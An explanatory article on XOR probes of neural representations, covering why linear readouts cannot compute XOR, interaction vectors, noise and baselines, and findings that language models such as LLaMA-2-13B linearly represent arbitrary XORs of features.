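# XOR probes as a test of neural representations: what their accuracy shows and how probe training changes it

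## What is an XOR probe, and what is it meant to show?

An XOR probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to tell, from the internal activity of a neural network, a brain area or a physical device, whether exactly one of two features is present ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or"). Researchers use this label because a weighted sum of the two features cannot produce it. If a classifier that can only form weighted sums succeeds, something upstream has already combined the features nonlinearly. Many researchers take this as a sign that the activity is in a form that supports further computation. How good a sign it is depends on what "supports computation" means and on seemingly minor details of how the probe is trained.

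### Representations, features and linear probes

At each layer, a neural network turns the input into a vector of activations, one number for each unit. This vector is the layer's *representation* of the input. A *feature* here is a property that an input either has or lacks. Suppose the inputs are pictures that vary in colour and shape. Let *a* be 1 for a blue picture and 0 for a green one, and *b* be 1 for a square and 0 for a diamond. The two features divide the pictures into four *cells*, written 00, 10, 01 and 11, with the value of *a* first.

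A *probe* is a classifier trained to predict a chosen label from these representations while the network is held fixed. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes as measuring instruments for image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the model. Two classes are *linearly separable* if some linear probe classifies every case correctly, which means that a flat boundary separates all of one class from all of the other.

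Here are made-up activations for a layer of three units, together with the truth table of XOR:

| Cell | *a* (blue) | *b* (square) | *a* XOR *b* | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | 3h₁ + 2h₂ − 6h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The rule h₁ > 2 picks out the blue pictures, and h₂ > 2 picks out the squares. A probe for XOR needs all three units. The sum in the last column is 11 where XOR is true and 5 where it is false, so a threshold of 8 separates the classes. No weights on h₁ and h₂ alone would separate them. These two units form an *additive* representation, in which each feature shifts the activity by a fixed amount whatever the other feature is (blue always adds 2 to h₁, and square always adds 3 to h₂). h₃ is the only unit whose response to colour depends on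 shape.

### Why a weighted sum cannot compute XOR

Suppose there were weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold t such that w₁a + w₂b > t exactly when *a* XOR *b* is true. The four cells then impose four conditions:

- 00 is false, so 0 ≤ t.
- 10 is true, so w₁ > t.
- 01 is true, so w₂ > t.
- 11 is false, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the conditions for 10 and 01 gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the condition for 11. If the inequality is reversed, the same argument works with all the signs flipped.

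Moser and Lunglmayr (2024), in *On the Solvability of the XOR Problem by Spiking Neural Networks*, explain geometrically why a linear threshold cannot compute XOR on two-dimensional inputs. By Radon's theorem, any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the regions they enclose) overlap. A linear threshold cuts space into two convex halves, so it cannot separate these groups. For the four corners of a square, the groups are the two pairs of opposite corners, whose diagonals cross in the middle. Adding dimensions can remove this obstacle. Moser and Lunglmayr point out that one of the input encodings they tried does this before the network has done anything, because it places the four cases in a four-dimensional space. An XOR probe on a network therefore needs a comparison with the same probe on the raw input.

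Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single-layer perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, cannot represent XOR. Moser and Lunglmayr blame incorrect citations of this result for part of the collapse of interest in neural networks in the 1970s. Two layers are enough, as the textbook demonstration in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) shows. In the example above, a single extra unit that computes 2·max(0, a + b − 1) supplies h₃. XOR has since become a litmus test for any neural network, according to *Adaptive learning by extremal dynamics and negative feedback*. Some of the XOR probe's prestige comes from that test, which checks whether a network can *learn* to output XOR, but the probe usually examines a network that learned something else.

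### From XOR to every function of two bits

Recoding the two features best shows why XOR can serve as a test of usefulness. If *a* and *b* take the values +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, their product *ab* is +1 when the features agree and −1 when they differ, so XOR is true exactly when *ab* is negative. With *ab* as a third coordinate, the four cells become (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), the corners of a tetrahedron. A plane can separate any group of these corners from the rest.

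The same product gives every other function as well. Any function f of two bits has the form

f(a, b) = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab.

The four coefficients are enough to match the four cells, and each is an average over those cells: c₀ is the average of f, c₁ of f·a, c₂ of f·b and c₃ of f·ab. This works because the product of any two different terms among 1, a, b and ab averages to zero over the four cells, so each average isolates one coefficient. With +1 for true and −1 for false, AND is −½ + ½a + ½b + ½ab, and XOR is −ab.

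There are 16 Boolean functions of two bits, since each of the four input combinations can map to true or false. A linear readout can compute any of them from a representation that contains *a*, *b* and *ab*, and switching from one rule to another takes only new weights. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) suggest that a code that keeps many combinations readable might help an animal early in learning, because the animal can explore all of them before it knows which rule holds. A commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, an online post about language models, similarly suggests that later layers could use arbitrary Boolean functions of what earlier layers computed.

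Two qualifications apply. First, a thresholded sum of *a* and *b* alone handles 14 of the 16 functions, including AND and OR, and misses only XOR and its negation. Second, the expansion needs readouts that return the *values* of *a*, *b* and *ab*, or something close to them, whereas a perfect classifier only has to put each cell on the right side of a line. For example, if cell 11 is at (0, 0) in a plane, 00 at (0, 2), 01 at (−2, −1) and 10 at (2, −1), straight lines can separate colour, shape and XOR without error, but no straight line can separate AND. Cell 11 is the average of the other three cells, so any line that has those three on one side has cell 11 on that side too. Perfect probe scores for *a*, *b* and XOR therefore do not guarantee that a line can separate all of the other thirteen functions.

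### What "supports computation" can mean

Anyone who knows *a* and *b* can work out *a* XOR *b*, so a representation that carries both features also carries their XOR. Representations can still differ in the format of that information. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of an image file. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph would warn a person in time to escape. Later layers of a network can never hold more information about the input than earlier ones, but in the 50-layer image network ResNet-50, the error of Alain and Bengio's linear probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. Their probes measured how easily a linear classifier could use the representation.

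With that in mind, a claim that a representation "supports" the computation of XOR could be any of the following:

- **Readability.** A later stage that forms weighted sums could obtain the XOR from this representation.
- **Purpose.** The network computes the XOR because its task calls for it.
- **Use.** Later stages do draw on the XOR, and the output would change without it.

Probe accuracy on fresh data bears directly only on readability.

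An accurate XOR probe does not show that the network computes the XOR for a purpose, because nonlinear combinations of features arise without one. Alain and Bengio trained probes on an untrained network for handwritten digits. Its random layers cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2%, with the largest gain at the first unit that sets negative values to zero. The probes predicted digits rather than XORs, but h₃ relies on the same mechanism. Another commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* gives a more specific explanation for trained networks. If the same parts of a network compute two features, it will compute each slightly differently when the other is present, and a systematic difference of that kind is enough for a probe to detect the XOR.

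A probe's success also doesn't show that the network uses the XOR. Testing that requires changing the representation and observing the effect on the output. The XOR may not need to be linearly readable for the network to use it, since later stages can be nonlinear. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports on mice that had to combine two cues by an XOR rule to find a reward. A linear decoder cannot get the reward direction from cells that respond to only one cue, but a nonlinear decoder could, and brains have mechanisms that may allow nonlinear decoding. The later layers of an artificial network are also nonlinear.

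### Where researchers use the test

The gap between the claims is narrowest in reservoir computing. A reservoir is a physical system that engineers feed signals into and measure, training only a linear readout of its response. That readout is the machine's own last stage, so the machine can use any XOR that is readable. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Versatile Quantum Machine Learning with an Ultra-low Power Photonic Quantum Reservoir Computer*, fitted logistic regression to the raw coordinates of an XOR data set and got 33.3% of test cases right. The same method got 98.3% right on the photon statistics from their chip. The 33.3% exaggerates the contrast a little, since a line that cuts off one quadrant would get well over half the cases right. In their equations, the nonlinearity comes from joint photon counts at pairs of outputs, which contain products of the inputs that serve as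 the *ab* term. The mean count at each output is a sum of separate functions of the inputs, so mean counts alone are useless for XOR.

Many reservoir experiments use a temporal version of the probe, in which the target is the XOR of the two latest bits in a stream. *Temporal information processing on a 4,500-qubit quantum annealer* (Sannia, Menta and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.9% accuracy over five realisations, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. This version tests memory and nonlinearity together. The protocol also passes the state through hard thresholds between steps, so the score doesn't show which part of the apparatus combined the bits. *Scalable platform enabling reservoir computing with nanoporous oxide memristors for image recognition* (2026) provides weaker evidence. Its linear readout failed on the bare inputs and succeeded on the device's currents, but with only 12 entries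 for training and 16 for testing.

Some groups report average accuracy over all Boolean functions instead of testing XOR alone. In *Passive frustrated nanomagnet reservoir computing* (2021), the reservoir scored 100% on functions of two bits, but a control without any reservoir scored 99.6%. With two bits, errors on XOR barely lower the average. A linear classifier that gets three of the four input combinations right on XOR and on its negation, and all four right on the other 14 functions, still averages 96.9%.

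In neuroscience, experimenters train decoders on the firing rates of recorded neurons. Wójcik and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex of two macaques while the animals learned that blue squares and green diamonds meant a reward, which is an XOR rule with the class names swapped. In language models, the label is often the XOR of two properties of a text, which the model has no evident need to compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls probing a standard tool for finding safety-relevant concepts in these models, such as refusal or an implanted backdoor. It classes probes as a method for reading out information rather than for extracting causal variables.

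### Accuracy as a measure of quality

Wider research on probing faced the same ambiguity with simpler labels, such as parts of speech. Belinkov reviews this research in *Probing Classifiers*. A probe g maps f_l(x), a model f's representation of the input x at layer l, to a property z. The probe's accuracy therefore depends on the probe and its data set as well as on the model and its training data. Belinkov finds that authors treat high accuracy as a sign that the representation is of high quality or that the information is readable or extractable, often without defining these terms, and that they treat low accuracy as a sign that the property is absent or unusable.

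Belinkov's first worry is that a probe's accuracy, say 87.8%, is hard to judge without something to compare it with. For XOR, 75% is a more natural reference point than 50%. If the four combinations of the two features are equally common, an additive representation already allows 75% accuracy, because the rule "blue or square" is wrong only for blue squares. He also reports that probes can decode a good deal from the representations of randomised networks, so a trained network's score needs to be compared with an untrained network's.

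Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave probes random labels, which a probe can only memorise, and defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. Linear probes tended to be selective, and nonlinear ones less so. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) argued that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. Using such a probe would defeat the purpose of an XOR test, because a nonlinear probe can compute the XOR itself from *a* and *b*. Its success would show only that both features are present.

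Belinkov's remaining doubts are about whether the properties that probes find serve a purpose in the model's task and whether the model uses them. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on data in which a property never varied in a way that could help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict that property from the representations. When Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties that probes predicted accurately, the model's performance did not necessarily drop much.

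Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to defend, but that better controls have made relative claims feasible, such as how extractable a property is. Relative claims still need care, because although several studies found that different probes rank representations in the same order, ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse that order.

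## What does XOR accuracy measure in the geometry of a representation?

In the simplest case, every input in a cell produces the same activity, so the representation consists of four points, x₀₀, x₁₀, x₀₁ and x₁₁. One line segment connects x₀₀ and x₁₁, the points where XOR is false, and another connects x₁₀ and x₀₁, the points where it is true. A linear probe can classify XOR without error if and only if these two segments do not meet.

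A perfect XOR probe exists exactly when the two diagonals do not meet. By the convexity argument given earlier, a perfect probe has one whole diagonal on each side of its boundary, so the two cannot share a point. Conversely, if the diagonals do not meet, the flat boundary that cuts the shortest line between them in half at right angles has one diagonal on each side.

### Where the diagonals meet

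In three or more dimensions, two segments chosen at random almost never meet. Four points that do not all lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, and the opposite edges of a tetrahedron never meet. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the square with an arrangement in which the activity patterns for four stimuli are at random positions in the activity space. In the random arrangement, a linear decoder can read the stimuli's shape, their colour and the XOR of the two.

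When four points lie in a plane, with no three of them on a line, a straight line can make all but one of the seven ways to divide them into two classes. Either one point is inside the triangle formed by the others, which can happen in four ways, or two of the segments between the points cross, which can happen in three. Each of these seven arrangements rules out a different division. This explains why a commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* found seven distinct planar arrangements, each of which makes a different Boolean function and its negation impossible to separate with a line. The earlier example, in which lines could separate XOR but not AND, is one of the seven.

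The same reasoning works for any number of points, with the convex hull of each class in place of its diagonal. Moser and Lunglmayr turn it into a test that doesn't require training a probe. They append −1 to every activity vector, flip the sign of all the vectors in one class, and use linear programming to check whether the convex hull of the resulting vectors contains the origin. If it does, no linear probe can separate the classes.

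### The interaction vector

The *interaction vector* is

v = x₁₁ − x₁₀ − x₀₁ + x₀₀.

Half of v is the gap between the midpoints of the two diagonals. In an additive representation v is zero, so the diagonals cross at their midpoints. We can also write v = (x₁₁ − x₀₁) − (x₁₀ − x₀₀), the effect of colour on the activity when the shape is a square minus its effect when the shape is a diamond. For the three-unit layer in the first table above, v is (0, 0, 2).

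Let a linear probe have weights w and threshold t, and let a cell's *signed margin* be w·x − t if XOR is true there and t − w·x if it is false, so that a positive margin means a correct answer. The threshold cancels in the sum of the four signed margins, which equals −w·v. If v is zero, the margins sum to zero, so they cannot all be positive. The probe's weights on the two features themselves can move margin from one cell to another, but only the interaction vector v contributes to the total.

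A nonzero interaction vector is therefore necessary for the XOR to be readable, but it isn't sufficient. If colour shifts the activity by u for diamonds and by 2u for squares, then v = u, but the four points form a trapezium, whose diagonals cross, so the XOR still isn't readable. A feature whose effect changes only in strength never makes the XOR readable by itself, however large the change. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) uses *parallelism scores* to measure whether a network encodes a feature in the same way whatever the values of the other features. If the score is the cosine of the angle between the two colour shifts, it is 1 in this example, the maximum, because u and 2u point the same way.

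A change in direction is far more effective, since it can lift the points out of the plane, and any distance is enough. If the 2 in h₃ is replaced by 0.002, a probe still classifies all four cells correctly, with a weight of −6,000 on h₃ instead of −6. The interaction doesn't have to come from a unit that computes XOR. Here h₃ is twice the AND of the two features, and another commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* points out that almost any other nonlinear function of *a* and *b* would work as well.

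Perfect accuracy on four exact points shows only that v is not zero and that the diagonals miss each other, even if only slightly. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, consider this too weak a standard for a theory of what networks can compute. They call a feature *weakly* represented if it is only linearly separable, and instead require a readout that, for every input, stays within a fixed small error of 1 when the feature is present and of 0 when it is absent. The next layer can combine two features that meet this stricter standard so that their AND and OR meet it too. Features that are only separable can have an arbitrarily small margin, and Hänni and colleagues prove that in some such cases no single further layer of standard units makes the AND or the OR even separable.

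### Noise and the number of units

In real data, each cell is a cloud of points, because recorded neurons vary from trial to trial and a language model's activations vary with the rest of the text. With h₃ at 0.002 and a weight of −6,000, noise of 0.01 in that unit would move the probe's sum by 60, while the two classes are only 6 apart.

Suppose that, along some direction, the XOR-true cells average +ε, the XOR-false cells average −ε, and activity varies around these averages with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. If the noise is equal in all directions, the best such direction follows the part of v at right angles to both diagonals, and ε is a quarter of that part's length. A probe along this direction with its threshold at zero is right whenever the noise doesn't carry a point across the threshold. Its accuracy is therefore Φ(ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal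 distribution. When ε is a twentieth of σ, the probe is right 52% of the time, barely above chance.

Now suppose N units each carry a signal of this size, with independent noise. Flip the sign of the units whose activity falls when XOR is true, and take the average. The signal is still ε, but the noise has shrunk to σ/√N, so the accuracy is

Φ(ε√N/σ).

For ε/σ = 0.05 this gives:

| Units (N) | ε√N/σ | Accuracy | d′² |
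|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 52.0% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 69.1% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 94.3% | 10 |
| 5,120 | 3.58 | 99.98% | 51.2 |

The last row has the width of LLaMA-2-13B, the language model that *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* examines. At that width, an XOR probe can be nearly perfect even when the interaction is undetectable in any single unit.

The same square-root law appears in neuroscience and in the theory of superposition. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, note that two neurons firing about seven spikes each keep activity patterns as far apart as one neuron firing ten, because the squares of the distances add up (7² + 7² is about 10²). Hänni and colleagues build a layer in which each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and activates only if at least two of them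 are on. Averaging the neurons that receive both of two inputs gives the AND of those inputs. Other inputs interfere with each neuron, but the interference mostly averages out because few inputs are on at once. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error falls as one over the square root of the number of neurons.

Johnston and colleagues also give a reason for interaction vectors to exist even when XOR isn't needed. Compare four neurons that respond to blue, green, square and diamond with four that each respond to one combination, such as blue squares. Each picture activates two neurons in the first code, which is additive, and one in the second, where the four patterns form a tetrahedron. If the sum of squared firing rates is the same in both codes, the nearest patterns are √2 times as far apart in the second, so noise is less likely to confuse them. A population that only had to keep the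 four pictures distinct with limited firing would therefore do better with the second code, from which XOR is readable.

The last column of the table gives d′², where d′ is the distance between the two class means in units of the noise. Fascianelli and colleagues prefer decoding accuracy to average distance as a geometric measure because it accounts for the structure of the noise and they can test it on data the decoder has not seen. But accuracy levels off at 100%, so doubling the width from 5,120 would double d′² while adding less than 0.02 points of accuracy. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* therefore uses information, a measure closely related to d′. When two populations have uncorrelated noise, their combined information is the sum of the information in each.

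The independence of the noise does a lot of work in this formula. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* describes noise that looks exactly like the signal. A large population that receives its input from a smaller one inherits the smaller one's noise, and adding more units to the large population cannot average it away. If the shared noise has standard deviation τ along the XOR direction, the accuracy becomes

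Φ(ε / √(σ²/N + τ²)),

which can never exceed Φ(ε/τ). Let τ be as small as ε, a twentieth of each unit's private noise. The accuracy at 5,120 units then falls from 99.98% to 83%, and no number of further units would take it past 84%. In a language model, other properties of the text affect many units together, so the figures for independent noise are best read as what a tiny interaction *can* achieve.

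They also assume enough data to find the right direction among thousands. According to *Targeted dimensionality reduction enables reliable estimation of neural population coding accuracy*, estimates of d′² become unreliable when trials are few. Direct measurements of the interaction vector have the same problem. Wójcik and colleagues fitted each neuron's firing rate with one coefficient for colour, one for shape and one for colour × shape. With the features coded as ±1, the colour × shape coefficient is a quarter of that neuron's entry in v. Noise makes these coefficients nonzero even in a purely additive population. With n trials per cell, it adds an average of 4σ²/n per unit to the squared length of v. For ε/σ = 0.05, the true contribution is 16ε² = 0.04σ² per unit, so at 100 trials per cell half of the measured squared length would be noise. Taking the dot product of two estimates of v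 from separate halves of the trials removes this bias, because independent errors cancel on average.

### The 75% that needs no interaction

The rule "*a* or *b*" (the OR rule), which gives an additive representation its 75% on equally common cells, has the same score as a real interaction with ε/σ ≈ 0.67, since Φ(0.67) ≈ 0.75. The difference is in where the errors fall:

| Readout | 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 | Average |
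|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "*a* or *b*", no interaction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Interaction, ε/σ ≈ 0.67 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The signed margins explain the first row. With no interaction they add up to zero, so large positive margins in three cells require a larger negative margin in the fourth. Accuracy counts only the sign of each answer, so a large error in that cell lowers accuracy no more than a small one. The failing cell is not always 11. A probe that computes "not both" fails on 00, and one that computes "*a* but not *b*" fails on 01. If repeated training runs fail on different cells, averaging the per-cell scores over the runs can produce four scores of 75% and make an additive representation look like the second row, so each trained probe needs its own four per-cell scores.

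In one replication, a commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* trained probes on an internal model, using product reviews that began with "Alice" or "Bob". Accuracy was over 90% for the name and for the sentiment of the review, but at most 75% for their XOR, depending on the layer. The commenter had low confidence in the result. They also gave no per-cell scores, so the 75% could come from an OR rule, a modest interaction, or a mixture of the two.

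A baseline score of 75% can come from an OR rule even when the representation contains an interaction. When ε/σ is below 0.67, a probe that relies on the interaction alone is less accurate than the OR rule, provided that *a* and *b* are easy to read. A procedure that maximised accuracy would then produce the OR rule and score 75%. Practical training procedures minimise a loss instead, and some losses lead to the OR rule more readily than others. A score at the baseline is therefore poor evidence that the interaction is absent. Per-cell scores help detect the interaction only if the probe has used it. Subtracting the average effect of each feature before training would prevent the probe from using the OR rule, because *a* and *b* would no longer be readable on average.

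The baseline accuracy for XOR is below 100%, whereas a purely additive output can reach 100% on AND. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks to output the AND of every pair among 100 inputs. When ten or more inputs were on at a time, some of the networks with few hidden units learned to output roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs. This gives about 0, 0.4 or 0.8, so a threshold of 0.6 gives the correct AND for all four combinations of the two inputs. An accuracy score for AND would therefore not have shown that the interaction was missing.

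### Rare features

The 75% ceiling assumes that the four cells are equally common. If a representation is additive and both features are easy to read from it, a probe can get any three cells right. Its best accuracy is therefore 1 minus the share of the rarest cell, which is above 75% when the shares are unequal.

Many features of interest are rare. If two features are each present with probability p, independently of each other, both are present with probability p², and the OR rule's accuracy on XOR is 1 − p². At p = 0.1 that is 99%, the same accuracy a real interaction with ε/σ ≈ 2.33 would give on equal cells.

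Balancing the classes is the usual remedy for skewed data, and here it makes things slightly worse. At p = 0.1, XOR is false for 82% of inputs, and nearly all of these belong to cell 00. Giving the true and false classes equal weight reduces the weight of the false class as a whole, including that of cell 11, the only one on which the OR rule fails. Its score becomes

1 − ½ · p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

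| Frequency of each feature (p) | OR rule, natural frequencies | OR rule, balanced classes | OR rule, balanced cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 92.2% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 99.4% | 75% |
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 99.995% | 75% |

Only giving the four cells equal weight restores the 75% baseline. The weights must be equal in scoring as well as in training, because a probe trained on balanced cells can still get a misleadingly high score on a test set with very few examples from cell 11.

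The imbalance was extreme in Newgas's networks. In the standard set-up, exactly three of the 100 inputs were on at a time, so for a given pair, both inputs were off in 94% of cases and both on in 0.06%. An OR rule would therefore have been right about their XOR 99.94% of the time. To keep the common case from dominating training, Newgas reweighted the loss so that "both off", "one on" and "both on" counted equally. This weighting suits AND but would still be too generous for XOR, because cells 10 and 01 would share a third of the weight, and a rule that fails on only one of them would score 83%.

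Weighting also cannot make up for missing examples. At p = 0.1, a test set of 1,000 inputs contains about ten from cell 11, and at p = 0.01 it most likely contains none. Distinguishing an interaction from an OR rule requires the accuracy on that cell, which is then estimated from a few examples or cannot be measured at all. Researchers who can construct the inputs can avoid this by generating the same number for each cell. If two features never occur together in natural data, XOR and OR assign the same labels, so they cannot be distinguished by any score on that data.

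## Why can XORs be read from language models that have no evident use for them?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for finding a model's knowledge of what is true without labels. It takes pairs of texts that differ only in an answer word, such as "true" or "false". It subtracts from the model's activity for each text the average for all texts with the same answer word, then searches for a direction along which the two members of a pair get opposite answers. A group at Google DeepMind found that the search could settle on a direction that tracked an irrelevant word, such as "banana" in some texts and "shed" in others. Rohin Shah, defending these results, explained that the subtraction removes the answer word but leaves the XOR of the answer word and the irrelevant word, which the model represents linearly. In January 2024 the researcher Sam Marks set out to refute the claim that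 language models represent such XORs linearly, but ended up confirming it.

Marks thought this very unlikely, because the model would have to compute the XOR and set aside a direction for it without any benefit. He tested a general version of the claim, which he called the *representation of arbitrary XORs*: whenever a model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their XOR, even if the XOR is not useful to it. Shah had thought this was true in the case his group had studied and guessed that it was common elsewhere, but he had not expected it for every pair of features.

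### Marks's experiments

Marks used Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, 1,500 statements about city locations and 1,500 negated statements. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the 3,000 texts and "Bob:" in front of the rest, so that the four combinations of name and negation were equally common and the OR rule would score 75%. For each text, he took the layer 14 activations at the final full stop. He trained logistic-regression probes on 80% of the texts and tested them on the other 20%.

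The probe for "has *Alice* XOR has *not*" had perfect or very nearly perfect accuracy. Marks chose these two features because he could think of no use for their XOR. He got the same result when he moved the names to the end of the text and read the activations there, and when he used random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

He also repeated the subtraction from CCS, centring the negated and unnegated statements separately. No linear probe could then tell the two groups apart, but probes for the XOR of name and negation still did well. This is stronger evidence than the original score. Let *a* be "has *Alice*" and *b* be "has *not*". In an additive representation, centring by *b* would give cells 00 and 01 the same average, and likewise cells 10 and 11. Each pair contains one cell where XOR is true and one where it is false, so the baseline drops from 75% to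 50%. Centring does not change a real interaction, because each group's average is added once and subtracted once in the interaction vector, and so cancels out.

The XOR was much less prominent than the features. Marks computed the principal components of the activations, which are directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them. Negation was on the first component and the name on the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

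### Results from other models

Attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results. The commenter who tested an internal model on product reviews never got above 75% accuracy. Another group tried Pythia-70m, a model with only 70 million parameters and published snapshots from throughout its training. Their probe beat 75% only at the last layer at training step 16,000. That single success could be luck, since there were so many combinations of layer and snapshot to try.

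*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) provides indirect evidence against the strongest form of the claim, that models represent all XORs linearly. On a task about whether tokens agree, it compared linear probes with probes that could also multiply two linear readings together. Agreement between two binary features is the negation of their XOR, so if a model represented all XORs linearly, the multiplication should help little. Across several sizes of Pythia, it raised AUROC (the probability, in percent, that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) by 16.8 to 20 points.

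There is much more work on the XOR of *truth* and negation, which Marks also found to be readable. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes how language models separate true from false statements using two directions. Along the general direction, true statements are always on the same side. Along the polarity-sensitive direction, they switch sides when the statement contains a negation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applies the same analysis to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, starting from the average activity for affirmative-true (AT), affirmative-false (AF), negated-true (NT) and negated-false (NF) statements. The polarity-sensitive direction is proportional to

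(AT − AF) − (NT − NF),

which is the interaction vector of truth and negation with its sign flipped.

However, a model has an obvious use for the XOR of truth and negation, which tells it whether the city is in the country. To judge "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar", it helps to work out first whether Chicago is in Madagascar, and then flip the answer because of the "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports results that fit this order. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%, but by the middle layers the general direction was dominant.

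This case also shows that researchers choose which features to call "basic" and which to call "XORs". Given *a*, *b* and *a* XOR *b*, each is the XOR of the other two. In the early layers, it seems more natural to call the match between city and country a basic feature and truth the XOR. The ability to read this XOR is therefore little evidence about useless XORs, for which the name and the negation are a much better test. The ability to read this XOR isn't universal either, since *Truth is Universal* includes comparisons between numbers whose truth appeared only along the general direction.

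### Could it be chance?

A language model applies nonlinear functions to mixtures of its features in layer after layer. One might expect at least one direction among 5,120 to separate the XOR by luck. To test this, Marks shuffled the weights within each of LLaMA-2-13B's parameter arrays, which destroys what the model has learned but preserves many statistical properties of the weights. Probes could still read the name and the negation from the shuffled model, because the same word still produces the same input vector each time. The probe for their XOR did not beat 75%. (Some other probes on this model scored below 50%, which had to do with how Marks had split the data.)

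Marks concluded that chance was not the explanation. One commenter objected that a shuffled model is the wrong comparison, because training pushes a model towards representations that suit a wide range of tasks with little further processing, and random weights do not. This explanation also rules out chance, but it treats the XOR as a by-product of generally useful representations. If it is right, XOR probes should be less accurate in layers before the fourteenth, where the model has had fewer steps in which to build such a representation.

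Another commenter passed strings of +1s and −1s through random networks with ten layers of ReLU units (units that set negative values to zero) and connections that add each layer's input to its output. The XOR of two inputs was readable only if the string contained many copies of each input. This may be because 1,000 distinct inputs form 499,500 pairs, each with its own XOR, which is far more than a layer of 1,000 units can keep separate. If the string instead contains 25 copies of each of 40 inputs, there are only 780 such pairs. Language models represent many features redundantly, but the commenter wasn't sure they do so as much as this would require.

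Hänni and colleagues prove that random networks don't need duplicates if the inputs are *sparse*, meaning that only a few of them are on at a time. They consider a single layer of ReLU units with normally distributed random weights and no thresholds. If the layer is wide enough, then except with negligible probability, the AND of every pair of inputs can be read out linearly with a small error whenever the inputs are sparse. The required width grows as one over the square of the permitted error, apart from logarithmic factors.

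Their readout for a pair of inputs is simple. It compares the average activity of the units on which both inputs push in the same direction with the average of the units on which they push in opposite directions. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other input is on, the averages are:

| Inputs on | Same-direction units | Opposite-direction units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
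| One | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

When only one input is on, the sign of the other input's weight is irrelevant, so the averages are equal. When both are on, pushes in the same direction add up and pushes in opposite directions partly cancel. Without the ReLU, positive and negative sums would balance in both groups and the difference would vanish. Because the ReLU discards the negative sums, the group with the larger sums ends up with the higher average. Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives the AND. Since

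*a* XOR *b* = *a* + *b* − 2(*a* AND *b*),

and similar comparisons read off *a* and *b*, the XOR has a linear readout as well. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain what Marks found. They warn that a probe may detect concepts in a network that later computations never use.

If random layers make XORs readable, Marks's shuffled model should have passed the test, but it failed. The theorem applies to very wide layers with few active inputs, so one possible reason is that a sentence activates too many features for a layer of 5,120 units. Another is that weakening two features weakens their interaction even more. Suppose each feature shifts the input of a smooth unit *g* by a small amount δ. Each feature then changes the unit's activity by about δ·g′, and their interaction changes it by about δ²·g″, where g′ and g″ are the first and second derivatives of *g*. Making both features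 ten times weaker therefore makes the interaction a hundred times weaker. In a shuffled model, the name and the "not" are two of the many words that influence the full stop, so both features may be readable while their interaction is too weak to distinguish from noise. In a trained model, attention can make these two words influence the full stop much more strongly.

### By-products of useful computation

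The shuffled control doesn't count against explanations in which the XOR is a side effect of something the model has learned. Marks favored one of these. Representing "first name is Michael AND last name is Jordan" is useful for processing text about basketball. Using the formula above, a probe can get the XOR of the two name features by subtracting twice their AND from their sum, even if only the AND was useful to the model. "Has *Alice*" and "has *not*" have no such meaningful combination. But many other features might each correlate slightly with their AND, beyond any correlation with either feature alone, and a probe could add up these weak signals.

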